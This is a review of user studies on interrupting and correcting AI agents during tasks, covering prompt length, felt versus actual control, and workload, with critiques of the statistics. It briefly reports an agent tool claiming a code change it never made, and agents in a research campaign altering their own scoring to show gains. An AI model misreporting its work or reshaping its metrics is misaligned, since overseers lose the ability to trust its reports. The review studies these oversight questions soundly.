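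PISTA pauses only when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that affects later steps, such as building a pivot table instead of writing formulas. It combines the minor operations needed for that change into one step. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and changes, and a short explanation. They can then continue, ask a question or edit the step by typing an instruction.

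An edit applies only to the current step unless later steps depend on what changed. If they do, PISTA creates a branch. It keeps the work before the edit, regenerates the later steps and saves the original version, so users can switch between branches and compare the results. If the Lisbon agent worked this way, changing the dates at step 6 would preserve the first five steps and replace the ones that relied on the wrong dates. But branching requires restoring earlier states, which is easy in a spreadsheet and impossible once the agent has paid for the flight.

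Yan and colleagues built a similar feature for coding agents. Their system, VibeTrace, displays a run as a chain of actions and lets the user return to any earlier one, give new instructions and continue from there. Their controlled study with 20 people tested how well participants understood a run and found its errors, so it does not show whether going back to an earlier action reduces the work of prompting.

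Sabouri and colleagues did measure prompting, in a study of 16 people, mostly graduate students, who each completed one financial task with PISTA and another with the plain agent. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating prices with a formula or removing duplicate entries. On average, participants met 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. Individual results varied widely, so a study of this size could easily miss a real difference in either direction.

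Prompts averaged about 13 words with PISTA and 28 with the plain agent. One participant's prompts illustrate why. With the plain agent, the participant used 40 words to explain which column to change, what to add up, where to find the prices and which items to ignore. With PISTA, the same person asked the agent to "apply the final price point formula for order 1 - 7". The participant was asking for different things, so the lengths aren't directly comparable, but the shorter prompt was enough only because the formula and its place in the spreadsheet were already clear.

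The difference in length is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats every prompt as independent. Each participant wrote several prompts, and someone who writes long prompts tends to keep doing so, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

### How many prompts did PISTA save?

The number of prompts is harder to establish. Sabouri and colleagues report an average of 4.00 prompts per session for the plain agent, but for PISTA they report 3.18 in one passage and 2.19 in another, without defining either figure.

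The 3.18 figure most likely includes all the instructions a participant typed, while 2.19 excludes those typed into the Edit box. The researchers' chart of prompt counts separates Edit instructions from ordinary prompts. The figures also differ by about one instruction per session, which fits the researchers' remark that participants replaced repeated prompts with "a single, targeted edit".

Another possible explanation is that both figures describe the same 35 prompts averaged over different numbers of people, perhaps because some records were missing. Thirty-five prompts average 2.19 per person across all 16 participants and 3.18 across 11. Checking this explanation would require the published data.

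If the explanation based on the Edit box is right, the statistically significant 45% drop, from 4.00 to 2.19, counts only ordinary prompts. But for the user, an Edit instruction is also a prompt, because they still have to decide what to write. With Edit instructions included, the number of prompts fell by about 20%, from 4.00 to 3.18, and the researchers report no significance test for that drop.

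Total typing probably fell by more than 20%, because the prompts were also shorter. At 13 words each, 3.18 prompts come to about 41 words per session, compared with 111 for the plain agent. In one passage, however, the researchers apply the 13-word average only to local edits. If the other prompts were as long as those for the plain agent, the total would be about 73 words.

People may also send fewer prompts because they have given up on fixing something. Many participants were reluctant to send the plain agent another prompt because they feared it would redo everything and break the spreadsheet. They may have left some errors that they would have corrected in PISTA, which would lower the plain agent's prompt count and make PISTA's saving look smaller than it was.

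As with DuetUI, several features could have contributed to the saving. Before it starts, PISTA infers an editable list of requirements from the user's prompt, a feature 9 of the 16 participants used. It also suggests questions and possible edits at each step. Branching was the most popular feature, used by 15 participants, but its popularity is not a measure of how much prompting it saved. Because the plain agent lacked all these features, the study shows only their combined effect.

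### Finding the error is easier than wording the correction

PISTA makes it easier to point to the step that needs changing. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is putting the correction into words. They argue that the gulf of envisioning reappears each time the user needs to step in while the agent works.

Some corrections are easy to word. If the Lisbon agent wrongly enters 4 to 8 May, the user knows the right dates and can type them. A correction is harder to word when the user only feels that the agent's choice of hotel is "not quite right". An Edit box lets them change the hotel without describing the rest of the trip, but they still have to work out whether they object to the price, the neighbourhood or the look of the rooms.

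PISTA suggests edits to help with this, but Sabouri and colleagues found the suggestions less useful when people were unsure of their goals. The researchers recommend offering examples of possible corrections, or alternatives side by side, at every step where the user might intervene. For the hotel, the agent could show a cheaper room, a more central one and a quieter one, and let the user react. The conclusion about wording is the researchers' interpretation, since they did not measure how long people took to write an edit.

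### Do corrections last?

A correction could save more prompting if the agent also applied it to later tasks. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed often had to repeat similar corrections because agents rarely carried lessons from one task to the next. Storing what the user said does not solve this by itself. In *TellOnce* (2026), which used simulated users, agents with a memory system called Mem0 still violated users' preferences in 57.5% of the checks where a preference applied.

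Corrections are also hard to turn into general rules, for three reasons given in *Decision Context* (2026). People correct the same behaviour several times, and only the latest correction counts. They attach conditions, such as "for enterprise clients". They also often don't say how widely a correction applies. If the Lisbon traveller rejects a hotel far from the centre, it is unclear whether the agent should avoid such hotels on every trip or only this one.

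Yan and colleagues tried to make corrections last by having a language model turn them into reusable instructions. On 20 programming tasks, each attempted five times, their agent succeeded in 68% of attempts with these instructions, only slightly more than the 65% without them. The feedback came from a program that sent stock sentences depending on whether the agent's solution passed its tests, so the experiment does not show whether real users would have fewer corrections to write.

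### A month of steering in 2,997 words

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, recorded what one researcher typed while steering AI agents for 34 days. The agents were competing in the Virtual Cell Challenge, in which teams predict how human cells respond when scientists turn down the activity of particular genes. The researcher wrote to a general-purpose agent, which managed other agents that ran the experiments. The managing agent could answer while the experiments continued, but some changes took effect only when it restarted them.

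The agents ran 4,550 experiments. Their official score rose from 0.104 to 0.234, which placed the team 123rd of 1,458 on the validation leaderboard. Over the same period, the researcher sent 178 steering messages with a median length of 10 words. The messages totaled 2,997 words, or about 86 words a day.

In only 20 of these messages did the researcher correct the agent's behaviour or set a rule for the future. In 55, the researcher asked about progress or told the agent to carry on. Another 32 concerned which results to submit, 29 suggested research directions and 42 changed or diagnosed the agents' software.

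Short messages were enough because the general-purpose agent worked out the details. For example, the researcher noticed that one of the six measures in the official score had always been zero and asked for the underlying error to come down. The agents changed their own scoring to show small improvements in that error, and the largest gain of the campaign followed. But the researcher had to raise the point four times over three days before a submission moved the measure above zero.

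Wang and colleagues also checked which instructions the researcher had to repeat.

| Instruction | Messages | Did the researcher have to repeat it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Six operating rules, such as submitting nothing without a request | 1–2 each | No |
| Use the idle processors | 14 | Yes, including four times after the agent had built a job queue for this purpose |
| Keep exploring after a small success | About 13 | Yes |
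| Consider whether anything is worth submitting | 11 | Yes, though a standing rule partly settled it |
| Read the literature while waiting for results | 8 | Yes |

The operating rules lasted because the agent could write them down and check whether it was following them. The other instructions required judgment. "Keep exploring" does not specify how long to explore or when to return to a method that works, so the right choice depended on the latest results. Similarly, for the Lisbon trip, an agent could easily remember never to pay without asking, but it might need several reminders not to waste time on tiny savings.

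The researcher sent fewer steering messages as the month went on, down from 7.8 a day in the first 11 days to 4.4 a day in the last 13. But progress slowed even more, so the number of steering messages needed for each 0.01 gain in the official score rose from about 11.5 early in the campaign to 19.1 towards the end. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise partly to smaller gains and partly to the judgments the researcher had to keep repeating.

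The 2,997 words also understate the human work. They exclude 124 messages about reports, data transfers and other tasks, as well as the time the researcher spent reading results. The software's developers also released two major updates during the month, and the team edited the agents' standing instructions directly. The record shows that a person can direct a month of work with a few short messages a day if other people maintain the system, though this researcher had to ask about idle processors 14 times. Because the record covers one researcher and one campaign, with no comparison group, it can't show that steering reduced prompting.

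## Do users feel more in control, and are they?

In three studies, people who could correct an agent while it worked reported feeling more in control of it. None of the studies clearly showed that the corrections improved the result. In the largest, people rated TaskVM higher than a chat-based agent for control and trust, but their interventions succeeded equally often with both.

Effective control is how much users' actions change the outcome in the way they wanted, and it can differ from how much control they feel. The Lisbon traveller may press pause, type the right dates and feel in charge, although the agent has already paid for the wrong week. Another traveller may save the whole trip with one message at step 7 and still feel little control.

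### An immediate feeling or a later judgement

Ratings may also miss part of what people experience. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish the immediate feeling of having caused something from the judgement a person forms afterwards. They measured the feeling indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between two events, because people who deliberately cause an outcome tend to perceive it as closer in time to their action than it was.

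In the first of two experiments, participants pressed a key, and a computer responded by speaking a command that produced a final outcome. The second experiment used a game to make the outcome more meaningful, and also asked participants whether they had caused it. Participants immediately felt in control of the computer's first response but not of the final outcome. They still judged that they had caused the final outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

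Researchers who study agents usually give users questionnaires after the task, so they record users' judgements of control. "Use 14 to 18 May" is a specific instruction with a result the traveller cares about, and people readily take credit for such results. Judgements can also depend on what people are told. Didion and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people worked with a computer partner. Participants said they had caused an outcome when the experimenters told them so, but their time estimates showed no sign that they felt they had caused it.

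### What TaskVM shows the user

TaskVM displays three kinds of facts about a task beside the live applications. Desired facts are the values the user wants, such as a flight from 14 to 18 May. Protected facts are those the agent must not change, such as a meeting on 12 May in the traveller's calendar. Observed facts are what the applications currently show. At step 6 of the Lisbon trip, the display would show "14 to 18 May" next to "4 to 8 May", so the user could see the mistake without having followed the agent's clicks.

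Users edit a desired fact to tell the agent what to achieve, and the observed fact changes only when the application does. The task counts as complete only if the observed facts match the desired ones and the protected facts are unchanged. A separate program checks this from fresh screenshots, so the agent cannot declare success itself. The program can confirm only what appears on the screen. Yang and colleagues point out that a page with the new travel dates does not prove that the airline has processed a refund.

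The researchers compared TaskVM with the chat-based agent by replaying recordings made in simulated applications. In one task, the agent was about to like a social media post about an overtime meeting when the experimenter announced that the target had changed to a post about inflation. The participant then had to redirect the agent, with a similar post serving as a decoy.

The software matched each participant's response to one of several branches in a script and played the corresponding recording. If no branch fitted, an operator steered the participant back to the script. The agent's steps, its errors and their timing were therefore the same for both systems, but participants chose how to intervene.

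### Higher ratings for control and trust

The 37 participants rated their control at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat-based agent. Each score is an average across the four statements paraphrased below.

| Statement | TaskVM | Chat-based agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could influence the system while it worked | 5.73 | 5.14 | 0.048 |
| I knew how to stop or redirect it | 5.68 | 4.43 | 0.004 |
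| I could correct things I did not want | 5.49 | 4.59 | 0.016 |
| Overall, I felt in control of how the task was done | 5.35 | 4.35 | 0.010 |

The largest difference was in knowing how to stop or redirect the agent. A visible pause button alone could produce that gain, because the statement covers only whether users knew what to do, not whether it worked. The difference in influence was the smallest and is also the least certain, because Yang and colleagues did not adjust the p-values for the number of comparisons they made.

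Participants also used the controls. Eleven of them rolled the work back with TaskVM, 17 times in total, while two did so with the chat-based agent, four times in total. Thirteen of the 17 rollbacks came in tasks that hadn't asked participants to undo anything. People will evidently use a rollback button if they can see one, though in this study pressing it only changed which recording they saw.

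Trust rose even more than control, from 4.36 to 5.54 out of 7. This score averages participants' ratings of two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The agent made the same mistakes in both conditions, so participants had no reason to think it was more competent with TaskVM. Their higher trust is reasonable if TaskVM helped them catch those mistakes, but risky if it only made the agent look well supervised.

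### Did the interventions work?

Yang and colleagues scored 35 interventions with each system, roughly one per participant, by comparing what the person did with the response the task required. With each system, 12 of the 35 interventions (34.3%) succeeded at the point of intervention and 18 (51.4%) by the end of the task.

These figures can't show that TaskVM gave people a feeling of control and nothing more. There were so few interventions that the two systems' true success rates at the point of intervention could differ by about 28 percentage points in either direction. The researchers treat the equal rates only as a check that the replay made neither system easier to intervene in.

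The individual results behind the equal rates are also very strange. By the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat-based agent, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one system were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and the chance of finding none would be about one in a billion.

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened. But if some people were better at intervening, they should often have succeeded with both systems. The study's schedule is a more likely explanation. Each person may have faced an easy intervention with one system and a hard one with the other, or success may have depended on whether the intervention came in the first or second half of the session. The 18 successes on each side are close to the sizes of the two groups that started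 with different systems, 19 and 18. Success rates broken down by task and order would test this explanation.

If the schedule did determine who succeeded, its balanced design would have produced equal success rates regardless of how good TaskVM was. The study provides good evidence that the interface changed how much control people felt they had, because the agent's behaviour could not have caused the difference. It provides almost no evidence about how much control they actually had.

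A replay also cannot show whether a live agent would have obeyed, so the researchers ran 36 automated tasks with a live model and scripted interventions in place of people. The agent met every requirement in 21 tasks with TaskVM, compared with 18 when it received its instructions by chat and 17 when it also planned in advance. TaskVM's lead over chat was only three tasks, and the experiment did not test whether users would notice a problem and choose the right correction.

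Fourteen participants later returned to try TaskVM with a live model on their own tasks. While the agent was sending a series of messages, one participant asked it to also find out whether a colleague could work overtime. The agent finished the original messages and then asked the colleague. Nobody complained of losing control, but the researchers did not compare TaskVM with another system or score the results, and the returning participants had found TaskVM much less demanding than the chat-based agent the first time.

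### Did people know what had happened?

To use a control well, a person has to know the state of the task. At certain points, Yang and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then answer three questions about what the agent had done, its current goal, and facts that affect oversight.

| | TaskVM | Chat-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70.4% | 70.8% |
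| All three answers correct | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 45.0% (9 of 20) |
| Individual answers correct | 84.8% (56 of 66) | 73.3% (44 of 60) |

The researchers report that people were overconfident by about 13 points with TaskVM and 26 with the chat-based agent, measured as confidence minus the share of fully correct sets. The whole improvement comes from higher accuracy with TaskVM. Confidence hardly differed, so people who felt more in control of the agent were no more certain that they understood the situation.

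However, the evidence for better accuracy is weak. Only eight people answered questions with both systems. Three did better with TaskVM, two did better with the chat-based agent and three did equally well with both. Participants also left six sets of questions unanswered with the chat-based agent and three with TaskVM, so the answers may come from moments when they were paying more attention.

Whether people were overconfident depends on what they meant by their rating. Someone who says "70%" may be estimating the chance of getting all three answers right, as the researchers assume, or may expect to get about 70% of the answers right. If they meant the second, the confidence of people using the chat-based agent nearly matched their accuracy, and TaskVM users were underconfident by 14 points.

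### Control ratings for DuetUI and PISTA

Participants also reported more control in the studies of DuetUI, which lets users edit a generated interface, and PISTA, which pauses at each important step of a spreadsheet task.

| System | Comparison | Control rating | Evidence about results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM (37 people) | Chat-based agent | 5.56 and 4.63 out of 7 | Equal intervention success, in a test that could not separate the systems |
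| DuetUI (24 people) | Stitch | 3.86 and 3.33 out of 5 | No measure of how well people's corrections worked |
| PISTA (16 people) | The same agent without its extra features | Higher on a 7-point scale, with no averages reported | 53% and 50% of requirements met |

The standardized effect sizes are similar, at 0.51 for TaskVM and 0.54 for DuetUI (p = 0.015). But the studies used different questions and comparison systems, so the similar effect sizes do not mean that the two systems give people equal control.

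The DuetUI rating comes from a single item on which participants rated both whether the interface gave them "a strong sense of control" and whether they had clearly understood the outcome of their interactions. A traveller who sees a budget slider shorten the list of hotels understands the outcome, but may have no say over which hotels the agent considered.

People also felt more in control of the interface than sure of what the agent would do. When Xu and colleagues asked whether the AI was predictable, DuetUI averaged 3.08 out of 5, better than Stitch's 2.69 but barely above the midpoint. Even with many choices, some participants felt compelled to follow the AI's reasoning, and one compared its prompting to an "impatient customer service agent" pressing for a decision.

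Trust in DuetUI was also easily lost. One participant said incorrect information had caused the "collapse" of their trust, which would be "very hard to win back". Some participants mistook the study's simulated data for factual errors, but a real agent that gives wrong information could lose users' trust just as quickly.

Participants felt they could guide PISTA towards the result they wanted better than they could the plain agent, and 12 of the 16 said PISTA gave them a stronger sense of owning the spreadsheet. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on steering relies more on participants' reports than on their performance.

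One participant trusted PISTA more and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which they considered a major advantage for workplace use. Another said, "even though I was checking it manually, I still trusted it more". The second participant fits Sabouri and colleagues' conclusion that people who checked more carefully trusted the output more, but the first shows that trust can also lead people to check less. Checking less was risky because, on average, half of the requirements were unmet.

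### A little control over a forecast

Experiments on forecasting suggest that people value having some control but care much less about how much they have. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and they earned more money if the forecasts were more accurate. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

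In the first experiment, with 288 people, only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. A two-point adjustment can remove only about a ninth of the model's typical error, yet people chose the model nearly as often with that limit as with the 10-point limit. Most did not use their full allowance, and those limited to two points moved the forecasts by an average of 1.3 points.

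People who could adjust the model made better forecasts in both experiments because more of them relied on it, not because their adjustments helped. In the third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made all 818 participants use the model for the first ten forecasts. People who could change its forecasts freely did significantly worse than people who could not change them. Those who could change them by up to 10 points did about as well as those who could not.

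The people who could make adjustments were nevertheless more satisfied with the process, and equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. They also thought better of the model afterwards. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of them chose to use it with no changes, compared with 12% of people who had been unable to adjust it. Feedback may explain part of that difference, because only the people who made adjustments had received any on their own judgement.

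### Does feeling in control protect the user?

A sense of control can be useful even if it exceeds a person's actual control. It can lead people to use a tool that outperforms them, as it did in the forecasting experiments. Shneiderman's operators, by contrast, switched off automatic systems they felt unsure of. People who feel able to influence an agent may also pay more attention to it. After using PISTA, people explained what the agent had done in more detail, making an average of 4.4 relevant points compared with 2.9 after using the plain agent (p = 0.015). They also noticed slightly more problems, 2.1 per session compared with 1.8, although that count includes problems PISTA pointed out.

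Features that make people feel in control may also help them understand the task, in which case the feeling is a sign of better understanding. PISTA paused at each step and described what it had done, which could have improved both people's explanations and their ratings. The feeling of control may not have caused people to pay closer attention.

The opposite worry is that people who can step in will relax and fail to do so when it matters. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found this in an experiment on automated recommendations. Participants preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human 66% of the time, and the preference rose by 7 percentage points if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and their decisions were less accurate when they had the option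 to adjust.

A sense of control can also encourage risk. Didion and colleagues cite gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. An agent's user could make a similar mistake by letting the agent make a payment because there is a pause button, without considering that the payment takes a second and cannot be undone.

The forecasting results do not fully apply to agents. The forecasters saw the same facts about each student as the model did and generally predicted less well, so leaving the model alone was usually the better choice. The Lisbon traveller, however, knows the right dates when the agent has entered the wrong ones. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes may improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. An agent's user often has such information, so a token amount of control could satisfy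 them without letting them correct the mistake.

Whether control protects people therefore depends on when they use it. Sele and Chugunova argue that the balance will vary with how reliable the system is, how much the person knows, and whether they can see and understand the information behind a recommendation. By that reasoning, a traveller who can see the dates on the screen should be able to catch the error. Someone supervising an agent's choice between two unfamiliar statistical methods may feel equally in control with the same pause button, but have little idea when to press it.

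Researchers could test whether users' sense of control matches their actual control by adapting the second forecasting experiment to a live agent. They could give everyone the same visible controls, vary how much those controls can change, and plant errors at known steps. If people with weaker controls corrected fewer errors but still rated their control highly, the controls would be giving them false reassurance.

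## Does it lower mental load and frustration?

Correcting agents while they work may lower mental load and frustration a little, but no study has clearly shown this. People rated their overall workload lower with DuetUI than with Stitch, and lower with TaskVM than with a chat-based agent, but neither difference was statistically significant. In another study, people who had suggestions to consider while an agent worked found the task more mentally demanding.

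Two other studies measured parts of workload, though neither asked people to correct a live agent. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, built a debugger that lets developers pause a coding agent, step through its actions and edit its prompts and commands. They asked 12 people to work out what had gone wrong in recorded runs. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles, some of them with an AI helper. In the table below, a lower score always means less load.

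| System | People | Comparison | Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuetUI | 24, using both | Stitch | NASA-TLX total, apparently 1–5 | 2.22 and 2.49 | 0.11 |
| DuetUI | 24, using both | Stitch | Effort, same scale | 2.32 and 2.72 | 0.034 |
| TaskVM | 37, using both | Chat-based agent | NASA-TLX total, 0–100 | 29.8 and 39.1 | 0.09 |
| TaskVM | 37, using both | Chat-based agent | Mental demand, 0–100 | 41.5 and 49.7 | 0.25 |
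| TaskVM | 37, using both | Chat-based agent | Frustration, 0–100 | 26.5 and 36.9 | 0.09 |
| PISTA | 16, using both | Same agent without its extra features | Mental effort, 1–7 | No averages reported | Not stated |
| AgentStepper | 12, in two groups | Raw log files | Frustration, out of 7 | 2.4 and 5.4 | Below 0.05 on one task of three |
| Puzzle helper | 66, in three groups | No AI | Time pressure, out of 7 | 5.4 (help button) and 5.5 (timer), against 4.5 | 0.048 overall; 0.11 and 0.07 for the separate comparisons |

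The PISTA study adds little evidence on this question. Sabouri and colleagues charted the ratings of mental effort but did not mention effort in their written findings, which cover control, understanding and helpfulness.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The p-value of 0.11 for DuetUI is too high to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the two systems were equally demanding. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) from about 0.6 points lower with DuetUI to 0.06 points higher. That range only just includes no difference, and it also includes a reduction twice as large as the one observed.

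Small studies often miss real differences of this size. For a within-subject study, a standard approximation gives the number of participants needed:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d_z² = 7.84 ÷ d_z²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). TaskVM's standardized difference in total workload score was 0.36, so a study would need 7.84 ÷ 0.36², or about 60 people. TaskVM's study had 37 participants and DuetUI's had 24. If the true difference were 0.36, a study the size of TaskVM's would detect it a little under 60% of the time, and one the size of DuetUI's about 40%.

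Xu and colleagues call the DuetUI study's statistical power robust, but they calculated it for usability and satisfaction, where the differences were about twice as large as for workload.

The two results point the same way, so together they are stronger evidence than either is alone. Combining their p-values with Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool independent tests, gives about 0.02. That is fair evidence that at least one of the two interfaces lowered workload, but not that corrections did so, because both interfaces differed from their comparison systems in many other ways.

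### TaskVM's benefit was uneven

TaskVM lowered workload by an average of 9.3 points out of 100, but only 21 of the 37 participants reported a lower workload with it. The 14 who later came back to try it with a live model had rated their workload at an average of 25.2 with TaskVM and 49.9 with the chat-based agent. Given the overall averages, the other 23 must have averaged about 32.5 with both systems, so the overall reduction came from the 14 who returned.

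These 14 may have come back because they had liked TaskVM. A system will always look good among people selected for liking it, so the split doesn't prove that a certain type of user benefits. But it suggests that the chat-based agent was a heavy burden for some people and no particular trouble for the rest.

The uneven benefit may also explain why the statistical significance of TaskVM's reduction in workload depends on the test used. Yang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings and so gives less weight to a few very large ones. A t-test, which uses the average difference, would give a significant p-value of about 0.035, based on the published effect size. But the researchers used the Wilcoxon test for all their rating scales, and it would be wrong to switch tests to get a more welcome result.

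When the 14 participants returned and chose their own tasks, their average workload rating fell further, to 15.5. Yang and colleagues do not count this as evidence for TaskVM, because the participants had practiced by then and the tasks and procedure had changed. Two participants' ratings went up. One blamed an agent stuck in a loop, and the other had trouble starting one task after another.

### Which parts of the load fell?

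Ratings on all six NASA-TLX scales were lower with TaskVM. The largest difference was in physical demand, which averaged 18.0 with TaskVM and 31.0 with the chat-based agent (p = 0.0085). This difference accounts for almost a quarter of the fall in the total score, so the lower total partly reflects less typing and clicking. Mental demand accounts for only about 15% of the fall, and its difference could easily be due to chance.

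In the DuetUI study, participants rated effort significantly lower with DuetUI than with Stitch. Their ratings of mental demand and frustration were also lower, but not significantly.

Both significant results come from sets of six scales, and testing more scales makes it more likely that one will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 for six. The effort result for DuetUI (p = 0.034) is well above that, and the physical demand result for TaskVM is just above it. The correction is strict for scales that tend to rise and fall together, as these do, so it weakens the two findings but doesn't overturn them.

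In interviews, six of the 24 participants said that DuetUI had reduced their cognitive load. One said, "This reduced my mental load significantly." These comments are weaker evidence than the questionnaire, on which all 24 people answered the same questions about both systems. The interviews recorded only what people chose to bring up, so they don't show whether the other 18 felt the same.

The six explained that DuetUI gathered and combined information and offered suggestions, which let them concentrate on refining the plan. This benefit comes from delegating work to an agent, so an agent that users couldn't correct might also provide it. One of the six also said that DuetUI could make simple tasks more complicated.

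### Less writing, more deciding?

Total workload might change little because one kind of work replaces another. Xu and colleagues speculate that DuetUI freed people from gathering information and managing the conversation with the AI, so they could put more effort into the task itself. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about TaskVM. Its users no longer have to follow a cursor around the screen, but they must decide which facts should change and which the agent must leave alone. The researchers call this "its own conceptual workload".

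With the change, the Lisbon traveller might write one short message instead of a long one, then compare three hotels and decide whether a better location is worth €30 more a night. The traveller might give the same workload rating either way, because the extra decisions could offset the reduced typing.

Records of users' behavior partly support this explanation. DuetUI users wrote less and clicked more, in about the same total time. Users took a median of 85 seconds to intervene with TaskVM and 66 with the chat-based agent. Yang and colleagues suggest that people were reviewing the task's state before committing to a change. But 16 of the 37 participants were faster with TaskVM, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.44).

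*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning with 24 people, gives the clearest evidence of a change in the kind of work users do. It compared two versions of a spreadsheet agent. One began editing immediately. The other, called Plan Mode, asked questions, proposed a plan and waited for the user to approve it before editing.

| Average per task | Plan Mode | Immediate editing |
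|---|---|---|
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| All other turns | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Share of requirements stated in answer to the agent's questions | 44% | Very few |
| Share of requirements stated after seeing the agent's edits | 14% | 41% |

Plan Mode saved less than one turn of repair but added two and a half turns of other work, and the finished spreadsheets were similar. Participants also said that Plan Mode drew more of their attention to the tool, which the researchers think may be because of its extra panels and buttons. Yet participants preferred it on nearly every other question, including how well they could communicate what they wanted and steer the agent.

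Kumar, Dutta and colleagues did not measure workload, and the added work came before the agent started editing, so their study can't show how demanding it is to correct an agent partway through. It does show that people may prefer a tool that takes more of their time, so longer sessions don't necessarily mean a worse experience.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that making decisions is demanding. The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. While the agent works, Sidecar lists decisions the agent has made without asking and suggests directions the user might explore. Sixteen people used an agent with and without Sidecar to build a web application or make a video. With Sidecar, the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 (p = 0.003), and the median for time pressure rose by the same amount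 (p = 0.044).

Part of this increase was bound to happen, because the alternative to using Sidecar was to wait or do something else. Part of it also came from useful work. Participants noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product, and they welcomed the chance to think about the problem. But they found it mentally demanding to work out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the main conversation, especially when it concerned something many steps ahead.

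Sidecar cannot redirect the agent, so a user who likes one of its ideas has to move it into the main chat. The load of keeping two conversations in mind may not arise when people can edit the agent's work directly. PISTA, for example, shows the formula behind a change, so a user can check one formula instead of 500 altered cells. But one PISTA participant still described having to "review every action" and put their own "mental model in".

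These findings make it plausible that the kind of load changes, but NASA-TLX can't confirm it. Its mental demand scale combines all kinds of thinking into one rating, so it can't separate the effort of writing a prompt from that of checking a formula. To test the explanation, researchers would have to ask users separately about wording, checking and deciding.

### Time pressure when people choose when to get help

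Deciding when to involve an AI may also be a burden. In the study by Luo and colleagues, participants moved cars on a small board to let a red car out. One group worked alone. Another could press a button whenever they wanted the AI to make a few moves. The third chose in advance how long they could be idle before the AI stepped in. Both groups with AI help reported more time pressure than the group working alone, but neither difference was significant by itself. The other five NASA-TLX scales showed no significant differences.

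Each person worked under only one condition, so differences in how people use the rating scale add more noise than in a within-subject study. Luo and colleagues also chose a sample size to detect a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

If the extra time pressure was real, the price of the AI's help may explain it better than the burden of choosing. Participants started each puzzle with $3, lost a cent every second, and kept part of what was left as a bonus. Each move by the AI cost another 5 cents. On puzzles where people in the button group used the AI, it made an average of 24 moves. These cost about $1.21, as much as participants lost in two of their five minutes. The clock also kept running while the AI moved the cars, and several participants complained that the AI was slow.

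People in the timer group did not have to keep deciding whether to ask for help, yet they reported about as much time pressure as the button group. This is another reason to doubt that choosing when to ask put pressure on the button group. The helper was also a search program that always found the shortest solution, so participants never had to correct it. The study is at most a warning that an option to involve an AI can add pressure when using it takes time or money.

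### Two sources of frustration

An agent can frustrate users by giving them no way to intervene or by interrupting them too often. A Lisbon traveller will be frustrated if the agent searches for hotels in the wrong week and they can't stop it, or if it has the right dates but asks for approval at each of its 30 steps.

NASA-TLX has a single frustration rating, so it can't separate different sources of frustration. Suppose a new interface has a stop button but also makes users approve every step. If frustration falls by 20 points for the half of users who see an error and rises by 20 for the half who don't, the average won't change. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the interface had no effect on frustration.

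The largest difference in frustration came from the AgentStepper study, in which participants tried to understand an agent's failure under time pressure, either with the debugger or by searching through log files. The runs were already over, so participants could not stop an error, and nobody was interrupting them with requests.

In one task, an agent's tool had reported a code change it hadn't made. The debugger shows the actual changes after each action, so its users could see that the code was the same. In the two bug-finding tasks, people with the debugger succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and people with the logs in 2 of 12. The log users' frustration may have come largely from failing. Each group also had only six people, so one or two who were easily frustrated could have shifted the average considerably.

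Evidence about errors that people can see but not stop comes mainly from DuetUI and TaskVM. DuetUI participants often complained that they could not step in when Stitch went off track. Frustration was about 10 points lower with TaskVM than with the chat-based agent, although both agents made the same mistakes. Participants also felt much surer how to stop or redirect the agent in TaskVM, which could explain the lower frustration. But only 19 of the 37 participants rated their frustration lower with TaskVM, and the difference may be due to chance.

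Being able to step in also doesn't help with every frustration. In the follow-up sessions with a live model, three people were frustrated because their searches found nothing in the simulated applications, and four described failures such as repeated actions and endless retries. Users can pause the agent to end a loop, but they still don't have the result they wanted.

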